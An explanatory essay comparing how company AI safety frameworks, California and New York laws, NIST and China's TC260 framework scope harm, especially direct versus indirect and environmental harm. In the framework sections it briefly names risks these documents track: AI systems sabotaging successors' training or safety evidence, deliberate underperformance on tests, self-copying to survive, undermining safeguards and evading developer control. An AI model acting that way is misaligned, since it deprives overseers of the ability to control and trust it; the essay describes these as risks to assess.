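# What AI safeguards should cover: direct threats to people, or also environmental and other indirect harms

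## What direct and indirect harm mean, and how safeguards get their scope

AI safeguards are measures to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. They include tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release, filters that block certain requests, protection against theft of the model, and legal duties on the companies that build it. This work is part of "AI safety", a broader term whose scope is disputed. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament, describes both technical and sociotechnical approaches. Technical approaches focus on whether a system is reliable, secure and follows instructions. Sociotechnical approaches examine the system in the social and political setting where people build and use it. No developer or government can guard against every harm, so someone has to choose which ones safeguards should cover.

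For the most capable models, developers make much of that choice in safety frameworks, documents that set out which severe risks they assess and what safeguards each risk calls for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these documents as typically a set of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a certain level of ability, the developer applies stronger protections. That level, called a capability threshold, might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model for the ability, and a model that has it needs tighter security and stricter controls on use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the model-evaluation group that introduced the idea in 2023, lists twelve companies with such a document. The documents change often. Anthropic's appeared in September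 2023 and has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

### The choices that fix the scope

Anyone who drafts an AI framework or law has to decide which harms count. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident broadly in *Name it to tame it*, covering harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, and "harm to property, communities or the environment". Other definitions cover only harm to people and their property. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most capable models, counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage. The extinction of a wild species would count as a harm under the OECD definition, but not under California's if nobody owned the animals.

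Drafters also have to decide which kinds of causation count. Lawyers often start with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the AI model. Bengio and colleagues define a related idea, marginal risk, as how much releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Many large harms fit such tests badly because they have several causes at once. A contributing cause makes a harm more likely or worse but is neither sufficient for it nor its only cause. Under California's law, a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm, but the law covers only single incidents and a list of things the model does. The OECD definition is looser and includes harm to which a system "directly or indirectly leads".

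A safeguard's scope also depends on how bad the harm must be. A severity threshold is the number of deaths or amount of damage above which harm counts as severe or catastrophic in a given document. California sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophe, which is tens of thousands of times California's casualty threshold.

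Finally, scope depends on who is expected to act. A developer can test its own model and withhold it, but it can do much less about harms that arise from thousands of firms using dozens of models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the term "structural risks" for harms that would still have occurred after a change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (its fit with what people intend) or one system's safety controls. One company's safeguard on one model will not be enough to prevent such harms, and the argument for listing them in a company framework is weaker. A tax, a planning rule or a treaty might still address them.

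### Three distinctions that people run together

Direct harm is harm to people that follows from what an AI model does, or helps someone do, in a short causal chain. For example, a model might help an attacker write malicious code that shuts down a hospital's computers. Indirect harm reaches people through a change in some larger system, such as the climate, the economy or political institutions. Environment-mediated harm is indirect harm that comes through damage to air, water, climate, food systems or ecosystems. Indirect harm can also build up into a cumulative catastrophe, which is made of many smaller harms over time, with no single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls this kind of catastrophe "accumulative" and contrasts it with the sudden, decisive kind.

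Whether the environment counts in its own right is a separate question. Suppose a leak kills every fish in a remote river that nobody fishes in or drinks from. A definition limited to people would not count this as harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety more broadly, as avoiding unintended harm to "individuals, environments, or institutions". *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, also includes the environment in its definition, but raises the question of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. Most people would say that car safety means brakes and seat belts. Exhaust fumes also harm people, so this answer cannot rest on a preference for people over nature. It has more to do with how the harm reaches people and which regulator deals with it.

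The remaining distinction is between a model's abilities and its operational footprint, meaning the energy, water, materials and pollution involved in building and running AI hardware. A data centre draws power whatever its models are used for, and a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do, does not address that. A passage from Google DeepMind's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is about severe risks "stemming from high-impact capabilities", which would not include pollution from a power station. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, illustrates environmental harm only with examples of the footprint, namely data-centre energy and the materials and carbon in hardware.

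A model's abilities can also damage the environment. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) describes how digital technologies that make oil and gas cheaper to extract can raise demand for them. This is a rebound effect, a rise in total use that cancels part or all of an efficiency gain. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) sorts impacts into three levels. Computing-related impacts come from hardware and from training and running models. Application-level impacts are the immediate effects of particular uses. Systemic impacts, which include rebound effects, are long-term consequences of changed behaviour or institutions.

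"Direct" means different things to different researchers. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) uses it for AI's energy and water use, and uses "systemic" for the wider effects of AI's spread through society. An environmental scientist might call data-centre emissions a direct impact while a safety researcher calls the resulting deaths indirect, even if they agree on every fact.

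"Systemic risk" has several meanings. In general use it means risk that spreads through connected systems. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise from changes in behaviour, organisations or society "rather than directly from AI capabilities". In EU law it means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, so the definition includes a link to capabilities. The risk that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon is therefore systemic under EU law, but Bengio and colleagues class it as malicious use. Every signatory to the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for these models must assess four specified systemic risks, which Chin lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

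### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin addresses the confusion by describing each risk along seven dimensions instead of giving it a single category. Intent is whether the harm is deliberate misuse or an accident. Competency is whether the model succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want. Entity is whether humans, AI systems or both cause the harm, and polarity is whether one agent causes it or several do by interacting. The last three dimensions, linearity, reach and order, matter most for distinguishing direct from indirect harm.

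On a linear pathway, one step leads to the next. A non-linear pathway runs through feedback loops, cascades or unforeseen interactions, so a small cause can have an outsized effect. Chin's example is a tightly optimised global supply chain, where a minor disruption spreads until the whole system fails. Reach concerns who bears the consequences. They are internalised if they stay mostly with those directly involved in the activity, and externalised if they spill over onto third parties, which economists call externalities. Order concerns how many effects come before the harm. Mass unemployment caused by automation is a first-order effect, and the political breakdown that follows is a second-order effect. Chin says that pathway, reach and order are independent, so an externality or a non-linear effect can be first-order.

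Chin then applies the scheme to six catastrophic risks. The first three in the table are the ones that leading developers typically test for.

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
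| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalised | First |
| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalised | First |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalised | Second |

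Environmental risk, like the risk from CBRN weapons, is linear and first-order in this scheme. It differs in reach, because its victims include people outside the chain of production and use. So "environmental" does not mean "indirect" in every scheme. By the definitions given earlier, though, a death from climate change is indirect, because the harm reaches the victim through a larger system.

Chin's risk pathways, which run from a hazard (a potential source of harm) to an event and then to a consequence, help explain the difference between direct and indirect harm. For CBRN, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For environmental risk, the hazard is energy-intensive data centres, which lead to greater use of carbon-intensive power and then to "environmental harm". Chin notes that this hazard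 is "not tied to AI model capabilities" and that no single event triggers the harm. Accordingly, the proposed remedies for environmental risk are more efficient training and data centres, clean energy and carbon removal, none of which involves testing what a model can do.

The environmental pathway counts as "linear" partly because it stops at the environment. If it continued through a warming climate to failed harvests and hunger, it would include feedback loops, which by Chin's own definition make a pathway non-linear. Schön and colleagues follow these wider effects and describe them as spreading through feedbacks and as "nonlinear, inequitable, and potentially irreversible". Chin's historical precedent also extends past the environment to people. Chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners damaged the ozone layer, which is believed to have made skin cancer more common, including among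 people who had no part in making or using the appliances. Countries responded with an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

Some other entries are open to question. The victims of a biological weapon are normally third parties, so classing the reach of CBRN risk as internalised is odd. Chin's text lists the competency and order of gradual loss of control as "variable", but the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. The scheme is more useful for showing that "indirect" can mean at least three things than as a final classification.

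### Four cases

The three distinctions are easier to see in particular cases.

| Case | Route to people | What suffers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon used on people | Direct | People | The model's abilities |
| A biological agent that destroys crops | Indirect, through the food supply | Crops, then people | The model's abilities |
| Data-centre pollution | Indirect, through air, water and climate | The environment and people | The operational footprint |
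| An automated economy that exhausts resources people need | Indirect, through the economy and often the environment | People, and often the environment | Abilities in wide use, and a growing footprint |

Capability thresholds work best for the simple case of a weapon used on people. If a model gives an attacker help that was not available elsewhere, and the attack kills people, few steps separate that help from the deaths, and the developer is well placed to intervene.

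The crop agent may involve much the same ability. Bengio and colleagues define a pathogen as a microorganism that can cause disease "in humans, animals, or plants". But the crop agent harms people later, through hunger and high prices, rather than by making them ill, and how many suffer depends on food stocks, trade and relief. The model could pass the but-for test for the lost harvest and still be only a contributing cause of the deaths. A framework based on abilities might well include this case, while a severity threshold that counted only people killed in the attack itself would exclude it.

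Data-centre pollution also reaches people through the environment, but otherwise has little in common with the crop agent. Nobody intends the pollution, it has no single moment of release, and it would continue even if every model were harmless in use. One data centre also contributes far too little to any one death from climate change for the but-for test to be useful.

The fictional story of the automated economy comes from *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale risks by who is accountable for them. In the story, automated companies in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing come to trade mainly with one another. For years this makes life better and goods cheaper. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, with no single company responsible. By then, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down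 safely. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that requires no environmental damage, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

A safeguard limited to direct harm covers only the weapon. One limited to harm from models' abilities also covers the crop agent and, at least in principle, the automated economy, but not the pollution. One limited to harm to people covers all four, if someone traces each chain of effects to its end.

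### The positions and what divides them

The narrow position is that safeguards for advanced AI should concentrate on direct and severe harm. People can hold this position and still think other harms are important. Bengio and colleagues covered environmental impacts, bias, privacy and copyright in 2025 but dropped them from their 2026 edition, partly to complement the work of other bodies. A second position still focuses on harm to people but extends safeguards to indirect and cumulative catastrophes. Supporters of the broadest position want the definition of harm itself to include the environment, so that an AI system's emissions or its damage to an ecosystem would count before anyone could identify a human victim. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) surveys research on harms from AI that already includes environmental harm alongside misinformation, loss of privacy and economic inequality. Someone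 can hold the second position and reject the third, for instance by caring about the crop agent only because of the famine.

The dispute is partly about values, such as whether a dead river matters when nobody uses it, and more evidence will not settle that. Much of the rest is about facts and practice, including how much environmental harm AI causes, whether that harm could become catastrophic, and whether anyone can attribute and measure indirect harm well enough to set a threshold for it. People also disagree about whether a longer list of harms would win allies for AI safeguards or draw attention away from the dangers that developers are best placed to prevent.

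## What company frameworks, laws and standards cover now

Company safety frameworks and US state laws on advanced AI mostly define their scope by listing routes to harm, such as help with a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes control. Other documents, including a widely used American standard and China's national framework, instead list what AI can damage, including the environment. Severity thresholds also limit what documents cover, but the lists of routes usually exclude more. When developers have lowered these thresholds, they have added few new kinds of harm.

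### How Anthropic's definition changed

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published version 1.0 of its safety framework in September 2023. The framework defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that was "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it", and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. An economic collapse to which thousands of AI systems each contributed a little would have fallen outside this definition, because no single model would have directly caused it or been necessary for it.

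Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Catastrophic risk now covers the gravest harms that advanced AI could cause, with existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as the policy's examples. The definition no longer includes the two causal tests or the figures. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses the numerical thresholds in laws such as California's in separate documents. Anthropic does not specify which global systems it means. On an ordinary reading, the phrase could cover the financial system, the food supply or the climate, though the policy never mentions the natural environment.

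The policy's thresholds are much more specific. Anthropic recommends stronger protections in four situations:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- A model can stand in for the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
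- AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI systems can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

The thresholds for sabotage and research would fit badly under the 2023 definition. Sabotage counts if it leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", so the AI system only has to be a contributing cause. Anthropic is thinking mainly of systems used inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. The harm from research is even less direct, because a model speeds up research, the results shift power between states, and people suffer only if that shift leads to conflict or coercion.

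Anthropic's research threshold names energy as a field of concern, along with robotics, weapons and AI itself, but because of power between states rather than emissions. For now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it finds progress there easier to assess. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. It has no comparable measure for the destabilisation of global systems.

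Anthropic seems to have been assessing these indirect routes before its policy adopted the broader definition. According to the policy's change log, the company added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. By May 2025 its scenarios for that threshold included sabotage by AI systems inside the company. The definition's current wording is more recent than both, since it refers to SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. The four updates since then have revised existing thresholds and procedures without adding a new area of risk.

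The rewritten policy treats causation differently. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses how much risk remains in absolute terms after its safeguards. The company commits to acknowledging significant risks even where its own models add little to the danger from other developers' models. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on that addition being small, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. The but-for test therefore no longer decides whether Anthropic counts a risk, but it remains part of the threshold for new weapons, which compares a team using the model with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023.

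Each risk report must also explain how the company chose the catastrophic risks it assessed, which must include at least those behind the four thresholds. Anthropic could add the collapse of a food system to its next report, but the policy doesn't require it to. Anthropic says the policy focuses on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, while its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns.

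### The other company frameworks

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, still uses figures. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. These are the same magnitudes as in Anthropic's 2023 examples, but OpenAI's definition doesn't require the harm to be direct. Economic damage could include the losses from a ruined fishery, if they were large enough.

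The narrowing comes when OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track, using five criteria, one of which excludes harm that is both slow and possible to remedy. Version 2, dated April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI lists five more areas for research:

- long-range autonomy;
- deliberate underperformance in tests, known as sandbagging;
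- the ability of a model to copy itself and survive;
- the undermining of safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological threats.

All eight areas concern weapons, cyberattacks or the control of AI systems. If a model caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by speeding up deforestation, the damage would meet the definition of severe harm, but no tracked category would lead OpenAI to look for that ability.

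Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) covers severe risks in four domains: CBRN threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain of AI research and misalignment. It has no numerical threshold. Google sets each threshold by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and working out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. A model that reaches none of the thresholds is "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for development and deployment. Under this rule, no amount of energy use can make a model's risk unacceptable. Google has other responsibility practices for risks outside the framework.

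Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm. Google has set these thresholds only in areas the framework already covered, namely CBRN threats and AI systems that might undermine human control.

Google's framework covers structural risks, which no change to a single system or person would prevent, only in part. Google is concerned that models able to speed up AI research could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks", and it lists structural risks among the ways this could lead to severe harm. A company's test of whether a model can speed up AI research might therefore give some warning of a wider social problem. The framework has no threshold for structural risks that arise in other ways, such as heavy economic dependence on AI.

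Google's treatment of manipulation shows how the speed of a harm can affect the protection against it. The company calls its threshold for manipulation exploratory. It argues against security measures that would seriously hold back innovation, because harm from manipulation tends to develop more slowly and society can defend itself. This argument is reasonable where people notice slow harm and respond to it, but weaker where the damage becomes hard to reverse before anyone acts.

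Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* excludes slow harm more explicitly. Version 2 (April 2026) covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. It counts an outcome as catastrophic only if, among other conditions, people feel the effects immediately or nobody can feasibly remedy them. Meta accepts that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable" and calls them serious, but leaves them to other processes in the company.

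The causal wording in Meta's framework has also changed. In 2025 the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Now it is whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one, which Meta explains as being a material factor in the outcome. This covers more cases, because a model can be a material factor even if an attacker had other means of succeeding. But Meta still defines a catastrophic outcome as one that could plausibly come about "as a direct result of access to Frontier AI", so the broader test applies only to outcomes that meet this stricter definition.

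Two of Meta's own scenarios come close to the kinds of harm that its criteria exclude. One is large-scale fraud, in which AI systems find victims, win their trust and move the money. Each victim's loss may be small, but the losses add up over many incidents. Meta plans to identify the steps that currently hold scammers back and measure whether a model could remove them. The other is a gradual loss of human oversight as organisations come to depend on AI and people's skills decline. Meta lists this for further research and does not yet use it to set a threshold. The fraud example suggests that a company can test for some cumulative harms, at least when they result from a specific AI ability.

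xAI, the developer of the Grok models, divides the risks in its 2025 framework into malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use it pays particular attention to requests with a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The attacks it has in mind are those with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Most of these companies compare a model with some earlier or alternative state of the world, which is a form of the but-for test. The baselines differ:

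- OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the tools available in 2021.
- Google asks what additional harm a model would bring compared with a world without generative AI.
- Meta requires that nobody could bring about the outcome, on that scale or at that cost, without general-purpose AI.

An early baseline counts more harm, because a model's help still counts even if other recent models offer the same help. But all of these comparisons need an outcome that someone can describe in advance and then test with and without AI. An attack on a city meets that requirement better than a slow change in how an economy uses land and water.

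### California, New York and OpenAI's second framework

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

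- gives expert-level help with the creation or release of a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

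"Materially contribute" is a fairly broad causal test, since a model can contribute to a disaster that might have happened anyway. The "single incident" condition and the three routes limit the law more. For example, if air pollution from gas turbines that power a data centre killed more than 50 people over several years, the deaths would not come from a single incident. They would also not result from any of the three routes, because the pollution comes from the turbines and not from the model's conduct. Both points would still hold if the threshold were lowered from 50 people to five.

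The RAISE Act, as passed by New York's legislature in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property. A developer's use, storage or release of a model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The harm also had to come through either a CBRN weapon or conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person committed it. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in it, and that person's actions had to be reasonably preventable and a foreseeable result of those activities.

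Unlike California's definition, the one in the June text had no "single incident" condition. A model that stole small sums from millions of people could in principle have passed the $1 billion mark under the June text, but might not in California if the thefts counted as separate incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that closely follow California's law. The June text is therefore more useful as an example of another way to draft such a definition than as a guide to what developers now have to do.

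In 2026, OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements of this kind. It serves as OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 and as a summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice. It uses "systemic risk" to mean both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, which adds another meaning to a term that already has several. The definition includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. For harm to people, OpenAI lists only deaths, whereas California's law also counts serious injuries. But OpenAI gives these figures as examples of what the definition includes, so it may still cover injuries.

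OpenAI thus works with two thresholds, thousands of deaths in the first framework and about 50 in the second. The lists of risks are much more alike. The second framework covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and only manipulation is clearly new. It includes influence operations, election interference and other campaigns that could "undermine democratic processes". Because manipulation reaches people partly through political institutions, much of it is indirect harm by the definitions used here.

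Risks on the list can get different assessments. OpenAI estimates how severe and likely harm is from CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, and divides models into three tiers for each. It has no tiers for manipulation and describes its approach as exploratory. It also argues that monitoring after release is often a better response to influence operations than testing the model beforehand. An influence campaign depends on who runs it, how many accounts they control and who sees the messages, and a laboratory test of the model reveals little about these. Most environmental and economic harms would present the same difficulty.

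### Documents that start from what can be damaged

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations of all kinds. The framework sorts potential harms by whether they affect people, organisations or ecosystems. "Ecosystems" here includes the global financial system and supply chains as well as natural resources, the environment and the planet. Following an international standard, NIST describes a safe system as one that should not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment".

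The NIST framework also covers the operational footprint, recommending that organisations assess and document the environmental impact of training and managing AI models. NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI lists environmental impacts among twelve risks. However, the framework does not set acceptable levels of risk, so a company can record a large carbon footprint without having to reduce it. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

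A developer can draw on NIST's work without adopting its scope. OpenAI names the NIST framework among the standards that inform its approach to the most advanced models, but its own four risk categories do not include the environment. The two are consistent, because NIST offers a general method for any organisation that uses AI, while a law such as SB 53 requires something much more specific. A company's reference to a broad standard is therefore weak evidence about what the company assesses.

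China's framework is broader still. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. The Chinese word *anquan* in the framework's title covers both safety and security, which partly explains the range of subjects.

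TC260's framework sorts risks by where they arise. Inherent risks come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. They include false outputs, bias, stolen model weights and the loss of chip supplies through other countries' export controls. Application risks arise when people use AI wrongly or maliciously, or when AI agents and robots fail in use. The third class, labelled both "secondary" and "derivative" on the framework's English contents page, covers effects on society and the wider world.

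In its introduction to the classification, TC260 describes these secondary risks as effects on social structure, the ecological environment, culture and ethics, and adds that AI might even escape human control. It puts environmental damage and loss of control in the same class because both are wider consequences of the technology, regardless of whether a developer could test for them before release. The company frameworks treat loss of control as a central risk and omit environmental damage.

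Version 2.0 introduced the secondary class in 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the class in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* as covering job replacement, pressure on resources and energy, and ethical concerns. The committee also addressed more direct dangers. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, reported growing concern in China about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Version 3.0 adds a call for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, alongside its general aim of keeping AI under human control.

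China's TC260 framework grades risks by the setting in which people use an AI system, how intelligent the system is and how widely it is used, rather than starting from a count of deaths. It then matches countermeasures to the grade. Scale of use could be a helpful measure of cumulative harm, because a system that does a little damage each time may do a lot across a billion uses. It is less suited to measuring the operational footprint, because training a model can consume a great deal of energy before anyone uses it.

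### How the documents treat the same cases

The table compares the definitions of harm. The last column shows whether each one includes the natural environment. "No" means the definition leaves it out, even if some environmental damage would count as a financial loss.

| Document | Risks covered | Severity | Causal wording | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | No general figure | Ranges from significant help to higher odds of catastrophe | No |
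| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Counterfactual assistance" for known weapons | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, loss of control | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Materially contribute | No |
| Google, version 3.1 | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | No figure | Additional harm compared with no generative AI | No |
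| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control | No general figure | Substantially contribute, with a direct result | No |
| xAI, 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion, for malicious use | Foreseeable and non-trivial risk | No |
| California's SB 53 | Weapons, cyberattacks and listed crimes, evading control | Over 50 killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion, in one incident | Materially contribute | No |
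| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Weapons, crimes by a model acting alone | 100 or more killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | Caused or materially enabled | No |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Harm to people, organisations and ecosystems | Left to each organisation | No single test | Yes |
| TC260, version 3.0 | Inherent, application and secondary risks | Graded by setting, intelligence and scale of use | No single test | Yes |

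All ten documents cover a weapon used on people, and most of the narrow ones probably also cover a biological agent that destroys crops. In California, crops are property, so an agent that destroyed more than $1 billion worth of them in one incident would meet the threshold even if no one went hungry. OpenAI's first framework includes economic damage, and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons refers to catastrophic damage without limiting it to deaths. These definitions protect some living things indirectly, through their market value, so they might not cover an agent that wiped out a wild plant with no commercial use.

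None of the company frameworks or state laws in the table covers data-centre pollution, and even much lower severity thresholds would not change that. NIST and TC260 cover it in principle, but neither specifies how much pollution would require a developer to stop.

The automated economy that slowly uses up farmland and water could fit Anthropic's phrase about destabilising global systems, but it would cross none of the company's four thresholds unless it began with rapid progress in automated research. Meta's criteria exclude it as long as people could still reverse the damage. SB 53 would not cover it either, because no single incident causes the harm and the AI systems might never evade anyone's control. Their owners would be content with what the systems were doing until quite late. TC260's secondary class, which refers to social structure and the ecological environment, describes the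 case better than the narrower definitions do, but it does not specify which developer or agency should act, or when.

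## The case for limiting safeguards to direct and severe harm

People who defend a short list of risks argue that a safety framework suits only a few dangers because it is burdensome to follow. A company may have to delay a product, or stop training a model, because of a harm that has never happened. That burden is easiest to justify when the harm would be enormous, would leave no time to react and would depend on something the company controls. Someone can accept this argument without believing that climate damage, lost jobs or propaganda matter less than weapons.

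The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out this reasoning in detail. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It describes frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny, on top of the policies that many developers already have for a broad range of risks. In its view frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features:

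- The model adds to the danger, and is not just about as useful as an existing tool such as a search engine.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale, for example tens of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- There is a credible path to extreme harm, even if it is an unlikely one.
- The effects could be instantaneous, or irreversible once something has triggered them.

The last feature matters because such harms usually come with little warning, so a developer may have no time to respond once they begin. The Forum compares this approach with nuclear energy, finance and national security, where organisations separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. The UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The comparison supports ranking harms by severity, but it gives less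 support for leaving out the environment, because the US emergency agency FEMA, which the Forum also quotes, includes extraordinary environmental damage in its definition of a catastrophic incident.

The Forum adds that governments generally recognise the risks on the short list, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. That is a fair point about offensive content, for example, which people judge differently from place to place. It is weaker for environmental harm, since every UN member state has ratified the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

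### OpenAI's five criteria

Two months before the Forum's report, OpenAI turned similar ideas into five criteria, based partly on Meta's framework. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the risk it creates meets all five. The table applies the criteria to a biological weapon made with a model's help and to climate damage from data centres.

| Criterion | What has to be true | Biological weapon | Climate damage from data centres |
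|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path to severe harm in the capability area | Met | A path exists, but it does not start from a capability |
| Measurable | Capability tests can closely track the potential for the harm | Met, though results can be ambiguous | Not met, although electricity use is easy to measure |
| Severe | A plausible scenario leads to severe harm, as OpenAI defines it | Met | Met by climate change as a whole, uncertain for AI's share |
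| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or at that cost with the tools of about 2021 | Met when a novice makes the weapon | Not met, unless AI adds a great deal to emissions |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or no feasible remedy exists | Met | Arguably met, because much of the damage is hard to reverse |

One of OpenAI's criteria is that a harm be **plausible**. The company can describe the path to a biological weapon in stages, and its tests cover five of them: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The path from data centres to climate damage, through electricity from fossil fuels, is also easy to describe. It fails the criterion only because OpenAI looks for harm "in the capability area", and emissions depend on hardware, power supply and amount of use. That limit is sensible for a document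 about capabilities, but it gives no reason to think the harm is unlikely. A model that could help someone design a crop disease would easily meet the criterion.

**Measurable.** OpenAI's biological tests cover such things as whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work or order materials online. No test of this kind tracks emissions, so climate damage fails the measurability criterion as written. Yet a company can meter its electricity far more precisely than it can estimate a novice's chance of building a weapon. It is harder to work out how much harm a given amount of emissions does and who is responsible for it. Capability tests are unsuited to measuring emissions, but a framework might be able to use another method.

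Some severity threshold is reasonable, because no company can prepare equally for everything. In OpenAI's scenario for the most dangerous biological capabilities, millions of people die. Climate change as a whole also far exceeds OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Whether AI's share of it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends on whether one counts a single model, a company or the whole industry. But a threshold applied to each company separately could miss a harm to which twenty companies each contribute slightly less than the threshold.

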